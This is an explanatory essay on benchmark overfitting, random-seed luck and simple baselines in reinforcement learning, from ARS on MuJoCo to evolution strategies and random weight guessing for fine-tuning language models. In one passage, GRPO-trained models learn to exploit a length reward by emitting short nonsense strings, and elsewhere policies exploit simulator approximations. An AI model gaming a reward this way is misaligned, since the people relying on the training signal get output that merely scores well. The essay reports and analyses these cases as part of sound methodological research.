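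In the version that Mania and colleagues describe, each step uses a new random function, and all the functions have the same lowest point. If the researcher fixes the random seed, the first function is the same in every run. The researcher can then try step sizes until one reaches the answer in a single step, and report a sample complexity of one. The answer is correct, since $x = 2$ is the lowest point whatever $a$ is, but the method will need more than one step on a new problem.

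Counting the trials doesn't fully fix this. To land within 0.01 of the answer when $a = 4$, the step size has to be within about 0.0003 of 0.25, and an evenly spaced search between 0 and 1 would need about 1,600 tries. Getting ten times closer would take ten times as many. By contrast, a step size of 0.1 works for any $a$ between 1 and 10. In the worst case it needs 64 steps to get within 0.01, and only 22 more to get ten times closer. So the published figure of 1 is far too low, while the figure of 1,600 that includes tuning is too high and grows too fast as the permitted error shrinks. Mania and colleagues argue more generally that the number of steps really needed grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, while the number of tries in the search grows with $1/\epsilon$.

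Mania, Guy and Recht acknowledge that reinforcement-learning tasks are more complicated and that researchers use more than one seed, but say that the argument is just as relevant. This is only partly right. With three seeds that begin with $a = 3$, 4 and 5, no step size reaches the answer in one step every time. But a step size can still overfit the benchmark. If $a$ always lies between 3 and 5 there, a step size of 0.25 removes at least three quarters of the error at every step, on any seed. The same step size would be slow on a task where $a$ is always 1, and would fail on one where $a$ is always above 8.

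### Lucky variants and local improvements

Selection can produce an apparent gain even if nothing has improved. Suppose a researcher tries 20 variants of a method that are all equally good, with a true average reward of 3,000. Individual runs vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 600. The researcher trains each variant on three seeds, so the standard deviation of each variant's measured average is

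$$\frac{600}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 346$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution and are independent, the best of 20 averages will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

$$3{,}000 + 1.87 \times 346 \approx 3{,}650$$

The researcher would see a gain of more than 20% that does not exist. The next table gives the expected score of the winner for other numbers of variants and seeds.

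| Variants tried | Three seeds each | A hundred seeds each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 3,400 | 3,070 |
| 20 | 3,650 | 3,110 |
| 100 | 3,870 | 3,150 |

If a rival method is just as good as the 20 variants but is tried only once, on three seeds, all 21 averages are equally likely to be the highest. The rival will therefore lose to the best of the variants 20 times out of 21.

On new seeds, the winner's expected score is 3,000 again. Testing on new seeds would not show that a real advantage, such as that of the 0.25 step size, is limited to one task.

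| Why the variant scored 3,650 | New seeds, same task | Other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luck | About 3,000 | No gain |
| It suits this task | About 3,650 | No gain, or a loss |
| It is better in general | About 3,650 | A gain |

Testing ARS on a hundred seeds can distinguish the first row from the other two, but not the second from the third. So most of what Mania and colleagues measured concerns luck, while their worry about overfitting to a small suite of tasks is mostly about the second row.

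Recht had run into the problem himself a week before the ARS paper appeared. He had written that policy-gradient methods did badly on a simple control problem, and a reader, Pavel Christof, told him that they worked much better with the Adam optimiser. Recht (2018) confirmed this in *Updates on Policy Gradients*. He then tuned Adam's settings on a harder problem, but when he changed the random seed, performance got worse again. He worried that each extra parameter made it easier to overfit the example, and that people in machine learning, himself included, deceive themselves by adding complexity to algorithms on a few benchmark instances.

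### What they recommend

The argument most directly supports the recommendation to tune on some problem instances and evaluate on others. In the gradient-descent example, a researcher would choose the step size using some values of $a$ and report the number of steps for others. Mania and colleagues also ask for many more random seeds, which would guard against lucky results. They don't think this is enough, because the problems in games and simulators differ from the ones people hope to solve, and the winner of a comparison might only be exploiting a quirk of the simulator. In 2025 Castro was still recommending separate sets of tasks for tuning and evaluation, with methods compared only on the evaluation tasks.

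Mania and colleagues also think it might be better to find targeted solutions to specific problems than to develop algorithms for many kinds of problem. This avoids overfitting mainly because researchers then claim less for their methods. If someone only wants to control one type of robot, customising a method to that robot is what Whiteson and colleagues call fitting, rather than overfitting.

For people who do want a general-purpose method, Recht proposed a way to compare methods across many tasks, six days after the ARS paper. Recht (2018), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning with Performance Profiles*, borrows a type of graph from research on optimisation. For each method $m$, it plots

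$$\rho_m(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of tasks on which } m \text{ is within } \tau \text{ of the best method}}{\text{total number of tasks}}$$

A method that wins one of 60 Atari games and does terribly on the rest would have a curve that stays near 1/60 until $\tau$ is large. When Recht plotted published Atari scores this way, the neural-network method DQN looked about as good as Blob-PROST, a simpler method with hand-designed features. But his measure of distance came from a statistical test on only five seeds per game, so some apparent ties may mean only that there was too little data to tell the methods apart. A performance profile also doesn't protect against overfitting if researchers have tuned on all 60 games.

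The remaining recommendations are to establish simple baselines before trying complicated methods, and to put more work into model-based methods. A model-based method learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, and uses the predictions to choose a policy. ARS and the methods it was compared with are model-free, so they look for a good policy without learning to predict the environment.

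### The linear quadratic regulator

As a simple baseline problem, Mania and colleagues propose the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which control engineers have studied for decades. The state of the system, $x_t$, changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

where $u_t$ is the action, $w_t$ is random noise, and $A$ and $B$ are tables of fixed numbers. The aim is to keep the average of the following cost as low as possible:

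$$x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$$

The first term penalises states far from zero and the second penalises large actions. If $A$ and $B$ are known, the best policy is linear, $u_t = K x_t$, and standard algebra gives $K$. The task becomes a learning problem when the method must find a good policy without knowing $A$ and $B$.

LQR has two advantages over the MuJoCo tasks as a benchmark. Anyone can make a new instance by changing the numbers in $A$ and $B$, and researchers can calculate the best achievable cost and see how far a method falls short. They can't make that comparison on HalfCheetah because the highest possible reward is unknown.

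Mania and colleagues tested ARS on one instance, which came from an earlier paper that Mania and Recht had written with Dean and others. Recht describes it as a rough model of three server racks, each with its own cooling device. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the racks' deviations from their target temperatures. At each step, the deviation of the middle rack becomes

$$1.01\,d_2 + 0.01\,(d_1 + d_3) + u + \text{noise}$$

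where $u$ is the action of its cooling device. The outer racks follow the same rule with one neighbour each. Each rack gets 1% further from its target temperature at every step and also picks up 1% of its neighbours' deviation. Without cooling, the deviations can grow by 2.4% per step, which doubles them about every 29 steps. Cooling is expensive, because the cost puts a thousand times more weight on actions than on temperatures. If a method mistakes 1.01 for 0.99, it will treat a rack as one that cools by itself and save power on it, and the rack will overheat.

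Mania and colleagues ran ARS on this problem with a hundred random seeds and report that it found nearly optimal policies. But it needed orders of magnitude more data than nominal control, the simplest model-based approach, which estimates $A$ and $B$ from observed data and then calculates $K$ as if the estimates were exact. Nominal control also needed far less data than LSPI, a model-free method that estimates the future cost of each action. LSPI needed less data than ARS to find a policy that kept the system stable, but unlike ARS, it had to start from a policy that already worked on an easier version of the problem.

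The size of the gap makes sense because nominal control uses how every part of the state changes at every time step, while ARS uses only the total cost of an episode. In an even simpler problem, pushing an object to a target position, Recht found that nominal control could estimate the system to three digits from ten time steps. A policy-gradient method needed thousands of times as much data. On the server racks, though, nominal control often produced unstable policies when it had little data.

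This comparison is somewhat unfair to ARS because nominal control assumes that the system is linear, which is true of LQR by definition. A linear model would be much less accurate for a legged robot, which behaves differently whenever a foot touches the ground. The result shows that model-free methods can be very wasteful when a researcher knows the form of the system, but it doesn't show how the methods compare when that form is unknown.

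LQR also provided a test of whether the additions to ARS work on other problems, and one of them did not. Rescaling the observations had made it possible to train Humanoid, but Mania and colleagues call the version with rescaling impractical on LQR, because the states grow exponentially whenever the policy fails to stabilise the system. In the conference version, they say that how useful rescaling is probably depends on the problem. This is the closest they come to showing that a gain on the benchmark fails to carry over, although it involves only one addition and one new problem.

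One instance is also less than their own argument calls for, since they say that running times are meaningful on a family of problems. More recent work makes such families easier to generate. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, start with the solution and construct a problem to fit it. They choose the optimal cost in advance, in the form $s^\top P s$ plus a constant, where $s$ is the state. They then let the system evolve, apart from actions and noise, according to

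$$f(s) = H(s)^{-1/2}\, S(s)\, (P-Q)^{1/2}\, s$$

Here $H(s)$ depends on $P$ and on how the actions affect the system, and $S(s)$ can be any rotation, including one that changes with the state. Each choice of $S$ gives a different, usually nonlinear problem, but the optimal cost stays the same. This keeps the main advantages of LQR without requiring a linear system. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents another generator, which can produce an unlimited number of varied control tasks.

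### Was ARS itself overfitted?

The most serious objection came from Reviewer 2, one of three who reviewed the paper for NIPS. The reviewer shared Mania and colleagues' concerns about MuJoCo but thought the paper failed to support them, because "the authors tweak and customize algorithms to specific problems". The reviewer wrote that hand-customised algorithms generally do well on specific problems, and that the strength of more complex methods is their generality. The reviewer also found it strange that the paper used V1 on Swimmer and other versions elsewhere, since a simple and robust baseline should be a single algorithm that works on every task.

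In the part of the rebuttal that the reviewer quotes, Mania and colleagues say they offer evidence that the field needs new baselines, benchmarks and evaluation methods. They write that a simple method can match more complicated ones under current standards, and that a more rigorous evaluation shows those standards are too optimistic because they rely on too few seeds. The reviewer remained unconvinced, and I can see why. The reply addresses luck with random seeds rather than the reviewer's objection, which was about customisation. ARS could be heavily customised to Walker2d and still get the same score on a thousand seeds.

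Recht gives a better reply in his blog post from March. He says he doesn't know whether the additions to ARS would work on a new problem, and that with enough "bells and whistles" you can probably convince yourself that any algorithm works on a small enough set of benchmarks. If ARS reached the top of the benchmark through customisation, a top score there is weak evidence that any method is general. The reviewer's objection would then support the argument about evaluation.

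But this reply weakens the broader case for random search, because the more ARS's scores depend on customisation, the less they show that random search is a good general method or that the neural networks it beat were unnecessary. Recht can claim without contradiction that random search did better on these particular tasks, and in the blog post he limits the claim to "these MuJoCo problems".

The reviewer said the argument would hold if plain random search performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Version V1, the closest to plain random search, partly meets this condition because it reached the reward threshold on every task except Humanoid. But it was much less efficient on some tasks, needing more than 27 times as many episodes as TRPO on Walker2d, and it too used settings chosen for each task.

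### Easy tasks or weak evaluation?

Recht concluded in March 2018 that "these MuJoCo demos are easy" and that conferences should probably stop accepting or rejecting papers based on them. In the conference version, Mania and colleagues put more emphasis on evaluation, and say that current methods cannot establish whether algorithms are really solving the problems. Researchers would need harder tasks to fix the first problem, but better experiments on the same tasks would help with the second.

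The tasks are easy enough that a linear policy can reach the reward thresholds researchers were using, which most people had not expected. But they are not so easy that every method does equally well. ARS succeeded on only about 20% of seeds on Walker2d, and SAC earned more than twice as much reward as ARS on HalfCheetah. A better evaluation could therefore have found real differences between methods on these same tasks. Using three seeds and tuning settings separately for each task was a poor way to look for them.

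The simulator may also be a problem. Recht points out that MuJoCo is fast partly because it smooths over the moment when a foot hits the ground, and that contact is what makes walking difficult for real robots. He shows four gaits that reach a reward of 6,000 on Humanoid, and none looks very realistic. He later wrote that the benchmarks seem to be more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than learning to walk. If so, using more seeds and tuning more carefully would only measure more accurately how well a method exploits the simulator.

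None of this shows that the complex methods had overfitted. A neural-network method could tie with ARS on Hopper and still be far better on tasks that a linear policy can't solve. Mania and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version that linear policies and a simple local search might be limiting on more difficult tasks, and they say that working out the benefits of more complex methods will require better evaluation.

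The tasks Mania, Guy and Recht used could not settle whether complex methods are more general than ARS. ARS policies have no memory, so they would struggle on any task where the right action depends on something they can no longer observe. The MuJoCo tasks also give the policy a short list of numbers describing the body's posture and motion, whereas many robots must work from camera images. Reviewer 2 may well have been right that complex methods are more general, but neither the reviewer nor Mania and colleagues had compared the methods on tasks for which nobody had tuned them.

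## Which other simple methods have matched complex ones, and where do they fail?

When a simple method matches a complex one on a task, it shows that the complex method isn't needed to reach that score on that task. The complex method may still be useful on other tasks, and a complex method may score higher on the same task, as SAC did against ARS on HalfCheetah.

Long before ARS, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio found in a 2001 paper that guessing a network's weights at random solved some of the benchmark problems of the day (recalled in Gan and Isola, 2026, *Neural Thickets*). They concluded that those benchmarks were too easy to test difficult skills, and did not recommend guessing.

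### Simple policies

Rajeswaran and colleagues simplified the policy and kept a fairly standard policy-gradient method. Besides linear policies, they tried a slightly richer kind that first turns the observations $s$ into a set of new numbers,

$$y_i = \sin\left(\frac{\sum_j P_{ij}\,s_j}{\nu} + \phi_i\right)$$

and then computes each torque as a weighted sum of the $y_i$. The numbers $P_{ij}$ and $\phi_i$ are random and never change, and $\nu$ is a fixed scale, so training adjusts only the final weights. The table compares the rewards with those that OpenAI's website listed for neural networks trained with TRPO. During training the policies add random noise to their actions, and the fourth column gives the score with that noise switched off.

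| Task | Linear | Random features | Random features, no noise | TRPO, neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 362 | 361 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,466 | 3,590 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,810 | 6,477 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 4,881 | 5,631 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 3,980 | 4,297 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 5,873 | 6,237 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

On every task except Swimmer, where the discount factor hurt TRPO's performance, the linear policies reached 79% to 95% of the neural networks' scores. Rajeswaran and colleagues say that the random features beat the earlier results on five of the six tasks. This is true with the noise off, but with it on, the random features did better on only three.

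The linear policies did so well partly because the tasks require so little. Each episode starts from nearly the same posture, so a policy only has to repeat one motion. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that their trained walker fell over after a small push and couldn't get up, and that the swimmer couldn't turn back if they changed its heading.

They then made the tasks harder. In some episodes the walker started lying on the ground, and the reward penalised keeping the torso at the wrong height. A policy with 500 random features scored highest on this version, followed by a neural network. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient. The harder task used the same simulated body as the benchmark, yet it revealed differences between policies that had looked about equally good there.

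### Simple search, and control without feedback

Salimans and colleagues kept neural networks but simplified the search, using evolution strategies (ES). On Hopper and Walker2d, ES needed up to ten times as much experience as TRPO, though it needed less on some easier tasks. They also compared ES with A3C, a policy-gradient method, on 51 Atari games. ES scored higher on 23 and lower on 28. It used about three times as many frames as A3C, but each frame took less computation because ES doesn't compute gradients.

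In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Such and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best networks and copies them with small random changes to the weights. Unlike ES, it doesn't average these changes into a direction. The algorithm trained Atari-playing networks with about four million weights and was competitive with DQN, A3C and ES across 13 games. As a control, they also tried random search, which draws networks at random and keeps the best one. The genetic algorithm did better than random search, but on a few games even random search beat DQN. Success on those games is therefore weak evidence for any learning method, but the same can't be concluded about games on which random search did badly.

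In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020), Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu used random guessing to measure how hard tasks are. They drew the weights of thousands of small networks at random and scored each network without training it. If many of the networks do well, the task is easy, whatever method researchers later use on it. Some classic control tasks were almost trivial by this measure, including CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole.

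Raffin and colleagues, whose rerun of ARS gave lower scores than the original, were testing a baseline that hardly uses observations. It moves each joint $i$ back and forth towards a target position

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin\left(\theta_i(t) + \phi_i\right) + b_i$$

where $a_i$, $\phi_i$ and $b_i$ are constants found by search, and $\theta_i$ advances at one speed during half of the cycle and at another during the other half. A standard motor controller turns the targets into torques. This is called open-loop control, because nothing the robot senses about its posture or speed changes the rhythm.

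The oscillators did respectably on five MuJoCo locomotion tasks, though they were not the best method overall. They also coped better than neural-network policies with noisy or broken sensors, as expected, because they mostly ignore sensor readings. Raffin and colleagues transferred the oscillators from simulation to a real four-legged robot with elastic joints. Policies trained with reinforcement learning transferred only with extra measures, such as randomising the simulator. But the designers had built in the most important fact about walking, that it repeats. The same controller could not step around an obstacle or pick something up. Its success shows that a controller can earn a fair amount of reward on these tasks without reacting to anything.

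### When should searching over weights win?

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2020), in *Exploration in Action Space*, offer a rule of thumb that explains many of these results. Let $d$ be the number of weights a policy needs, $p$ the number of components in each action, and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. Searching over weights should be more efficient when

$$d < p \times H$$

Random search then has to separate the effects of fewer random numbers. But a policy-gradient method has one advantage, because it uses the policy's formula to calculate how each weight affects each action.

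They tested the rule on three problems, two of which last a single step and should therefore favour searching over actions. The first is recognising handwritten digits, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Their network had 21,840 weights, and REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, clearly beat ARS. In the second, a linear function predicts one number from $d$ inputs. Their bounds on the number of samples needed to reduce the average excess error to $\epsilon$ are proportional to $d^2/\epsilon^4$ when searching over weights and $1/\epsilon^4$ when searching over predictions. Doubling the number of inputs therefore quadruples the bound for searching over weights but doesn't change the bound for searching over predictions.

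The third was a linear quadratic regulator with 100 state variables and a single action, so $d = 100$ and $p = 1$. The rule predicts that ARS overtakes REINFORCE once episodes last more than 100 steps, which was right about the trend but not the exact crossover. REINFORCE was consistently better up to 40 steps, and ARS needed fewer samples only at 160, by which point REINFORCE had become very unstable.

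On HalfCheetah, the rule strongly favours random search when the policies are small and linear, as in ARS. It is roughly neutral for the larger neural networks in ES, which may be one reason ES needed more steps than ARS on that task.

This kind of search may work for language models even though they have far more weights than a response has action components. A small model has 3 billion weights. A response of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) involves only 1,000 choices, or 150 million action components if every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 counts separately. But the rule is about the number of weights a task *requires*, and a model that has already learned a great deal may need to change very little. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, point to TinyLoRA, a method that got a model to 91%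 on the school maths problems of GSM8K by training 13 numbers.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Companies first pretrain a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it for particular uses, often with reinforcement learning. PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are the usual methods. GRPO samples several responses to the same question and gives response $i$ the score

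$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. It then makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, replaced this step with ES on all the weights of the model. Each update draws 30 random changes $\varepsilon_n$, lets each changed model answer the training questions, and sets

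$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $Z_n$ is the reward of the $n$-th model, rescaled so that the 30 rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is even simpler than ARS, since it doesn't test each change in both directions or discard the worst ones. Earlier work with ES had used 10,000 or more changes per update on far smaller networks.

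Qiu and colleagues' main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as $100 \times (6+3) + 50$. They trained the models on 200 problems and tested them on 2,000 others. ES used the same settings for all seven models. For PPO and GRPO, they tried two step sizes and two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and kept the best of the four combinations for each model. Every method got the same number of sampled responses.

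In that comparison, ES solved 60.5% of test problems with Qwen-2.5-3B, against 20.1% for PPO and at most 32.5% for GRPO. A revision in February 2026 added two stronger baselines from VERL, a widely used training library: another implementation of GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO, both with the library's default settings. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The column for tuned GRPO shows the better result from two group sizes.

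| Model | Before fine-tuning | ES | PPO, tuned | GRPO, tuned | GRPO, VERL | Dr. GRPO, VERL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 14.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 37.3 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 60.5 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 66.8 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 16.8 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 13.9 |
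| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 51.6 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 61.2 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 |

ES still came first on every model, but its lead over the best rival shrank on six of the seven. The lead fell from 28 points to about 17 on Qwen-2.5-3B, and from 14 points to one on the smallest Qwen model. The new rivals narrowed the gap without any tuning on Countdown, so a large part of the original gap came from weak implementations of PPO and GRPO.

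The revision also tested ES on harder tasks. A 7-billion-weight model trained with ES on competition maths was competitive with three published models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. ES raised a 3-billion-weight model's score from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku, and a 14-billion-weight model's from 0.2% to 29.5% on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. Qiu and colleagues report no reinforcement-learning scores for either type of puzzle, so these results show that ES can learn them but not whether it learns them better than reinforcement learning does.

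They also argue that ES is more reliable and less prone to exploiting flaws in a reward. To test this, they rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one. With a weak penalty for drifting, GRPO sometimes learned to output short strings of nonsense symbols, but ES did not, even without a penalty. They report 15.5 times more variation between runs for GRPO, but this compares the least consistent GRPO setting with the most consistent ES setting. Comparing the most consistent GRPO setting with the least consistent ES setting gives a ratio of about five. The experiment also used only two training questions, eight test questions and four runs per setting.

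### GRPO ahead after all?

A few months after the first version of Qiu and colleagues' paper, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached a different ranking in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They compared Qiu and colleagues' ES code with GRPO from the VERL library, using two models and four sets of problems. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons.

| Problems | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, ES | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B, ES | Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO |
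| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

Abdi and colleagues describe ES as within three or four points of GRPO, but it trailed by 22 points on Countdown with the Llama model. ES scored 15.2% there, close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues had reported, but GRPO scored 37.6% rather than their 14.9%, even though both groups used the same library. The two groups therefore disagree about which method is better on this model almost entirely because their GRPO results differ. They also measured accuracy differently, since Abdi and colleagues report each run's peak on validation problems, which inflates the scores of both methods.

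Later in 2026, Ba, Zheng and colleagues compared ES and GRPO with equal computation in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. ES used 32 changed models per update and GRPO used eight responses per question, because a GRPO response takes more computation to process. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth on harder maths. They measured how often a single answer was correct, and how often at least one of 32 answers was. The table gives averages over six benchmarks for the first three models and over four maths benchmarks for the fourth.

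| Model | One answer: before | GRPO | ES | 32 answers: before | GRPO | ES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO was better when only one answer was needed, but ES was better when 32 answers could be checked. Ba and colleagues attribute this to GRPO concentrating on responses the model already tends to give, which makes rarer correct solutions less likely. During training on GSM8K, the variety of the model's responses fell sharply under GRPO but barely changed under ES.

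Some of these differences are very small, so the pattern over all four models is more convincing than any one row. The maths average for the last model includes two sets of 30 competition problems, and solving one more of those problems raises the average by 0.8 points, which is nearly all of ES's lead over GRPO. ES also left the 7-billion-weight model slightly worse than before at giving a single answer.

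### Does ES make models forget?

Abdi and colleagues also periodically tested a model on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, while it learned Countdown. Under ES, the model had nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

They blame the size and spread of the weight changes. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their starting point as GRPO. ES had changed most of the weights, while GRPO had left about 95% of them almost untouched. One would expect this from adding random noise to every weight, because the noise in directions that don't affect the reward never fully cancels out.

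Ba and colleagues confirmed that ES moves the weights much further, by a factor of 41 to 44 in their runs, but disputed that this causes forgetting. They restored the weights that ES had changed least to their old values. In the three models trained on GSM8K, they could restore more than 90% of the changed weights and keep most of the improvement. The models also maintained their performance on tasks they had not trained on. With 32 answers per question, their average score on those tasks rose slightly under ES and fell under GRPO.

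Ba and colleagues suggest that Abdi and colleagues saw overfitting to a small training set. This is plausible, because over 500 updates on 200 Countdown problems, a method could easily damage other abilities after it has stopped learning anything useful. But Ba and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment, so both findings can be true. ES can make a model forget when it trains for a long time on little data, and large weight changes don't always cause forgetting.

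### Guessing once

Gan and Isola removed even the repeated updates. Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 copies of the pretrained model, randomly changes the weights of each, scores them on 200 training questions, and keeps the best 50. All 50 models then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. With equal training computation, RandOpt matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES in most of their tests, which covered maths, programming, story ordering and chemistry.

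Guessing works here because good solutions are common near the pretrained weights. Gan and Isola made 500 random changes to models of different sizes and counted how many of the changed models did at least as well as the originals. Between a model with 0.5 billion weights and one with 32 billion, the share rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. They suggest this might partly explain why training a language model on random rewards sometimes improves it, since a step in an arbitrary direction has a fair chance of helping.

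The improved models are usually specialists, better at one task and worse at others. To see where they come from, Gan and Isola built a small network that predicts the next point of a curve, and tested how 1,000 randomly changed copies continued a straight line. When the network was untrained, the changes made hardly any difference. When it had been trained only on straight lines, it was already nearly perfect and had nothing to gain from the changes. When it had been trained on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, the copies continued the line in many different ways, and some of them got it right. Varied pretraining seems to leave many skills close together, so that a small random change can switch the network from one to another.

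A different kind of experiment supports this. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by adding a list of numbers, the same for every question, to the model's internal state at each layer. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, matching LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains far more numbers. A list that is the same for every question cannot contain the answers to new ones, so the model must already have been able to answer them.

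These results make it less impressive that ES or random guessing can match GRPO on such tasks. As with the MuJoCo benchmarks, a task that almost any method can solve is a poor test for comparing methods. Gan and Isola use RandOpt mainly as a probe, and conclude that the choice of fine-tuning method matters little once pretraining is good enough. RandOpt's score stayed near zero on models without pretraining.

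### What the guesses cannot do

Much of RandOpt's advantage comes from voting. In Gan and Isola's main comparison, PPO and GRPO usually gave a single answer, while RandOpt combined 50. When every method used voting, PPO, GRPO and ES all reached about 79% on Countdown with one 7-billion-weight model. On GSM8K with the smallest Qwen model, ES scored 42.6% with one answer and 61.2% with a vote, the same as RandOpt. Selecting good models also helps, since on most benchmarks RandOpt beat a vote among the original model's own answers.

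Part of the improvement also comes from better formatting. In Gan and Isola's test of a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points on questions where the original model had the right number in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points on questions it had actually got wrong. A large part of GRPO's gain on the same test also came from formatting.

Cendra and colleagues measured how good the single best guess is by rerunning RandOpt on Qwen2.5 models with 1,000 random changes. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

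| Task and model size | Original model | Best single guess | Vote of the best 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 12.2 | 14.6 | 36.0 |
| Countdown, 3B | 15.5 | 18.9 | 50.1 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 43.8 | 44.0 | 47.1 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 61.5 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 41.0 | 39.8 | 53.6 |

A single guess brought only a few points, and on MATH-500 it made the model slightly worse. ES, which also produces a single model, reached 60.5% on Countdown with the 3-billion-weight model in Qiu and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different prompts and test questions, but the gap is so large that much of ES's gain must come from its repeated updates. The vote also takes a lot of compute. With 5,000 guesses and 200 training questions, the search generates a million solutions, and afterwards every new question requires 50 answers instead of one. Gan and Isola reduced the compute needed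 for each new question by training one model to imitate the 50, which kept most of the gain on GSM8K.

Choosing the best of many guesses also favors lucky ones, just as choosing the best of 20 equally good variants does. Cendra and colleagues used a guided search to find 200 modified models for GSM8K and ranked them by their score on the 200 questions used for selection. Among the top models, the selection score rose from about 80% to 88% while accuracy on the test questions stayed at about 68%, so the last eight points came from fitting the selection questions. Using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 raised the test accuracy of both the best and the worst runs by more than two points.

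Random guessing seems unable to produce some abilities. Gröger and colleagues repeated the search on their 18 models, with 300 random changes for each task, and checked whether any of the 20 best changes still helped on new questions. On GSM8K, at least one did in 12 of the models. They then tried nine behaviours, including answering in a given language or persona, returning the last word of the input, and applying an arbitrary letter cipher. For three of these, the search found no improvement in any model.

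Their explanation is that each behaviour corresponds to a region of internal states, and that a random change succeeds only if it lands there. They had measured the size of these regions separately, by scaling and rotating the fixed push that produces each behaviour until it stopped working. The search never succeeded in the quarter of cases with the smallest regions, and succeeded 17% of the time in the quarter with the largest. A search with 5,000 changes, as in the original work, might have found some of the missing improvements. But training reached behaviours that the random search missed, so the choice of method matters on those tasks.

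## How much of a reported gain can come from random seeds, tuning and code details?

Qiu et al. and Abdi et al. got very different scores from GRPO on Countdown, although both groups trained the same small Llama model with the same library. If two runs of nominally the same method can differ this much, a smaller difference between two methods is hard to interpret.

Lucky random seeds can make a method look better when it isn't. Extra tuning and code details that the paper doesn't highlight more often produce a real gain on the benchmark, but one that the paper credits to the wrong cause. Researchers have measured these effects mainly by rerunning published methods many times.

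### Random seeds

Small chance differences tend to grow during reinforcement learning. Patterson and colleagues point out that an agent generates its own training data, and that the quality of the data depends on what the agent has learned so far. Two agents with slightly different starting weights will try different actions, see different states and become more different as they learn.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of two different methods, and a t-test averaged over the whole of training gave $p = 0.0016$. A difference that large should occur by chance about once in 600 comparisons.

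There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the two groups' averages are bound to differ much more in a few of those splits than in the rest. The experiment therefore shows that averages over five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do.

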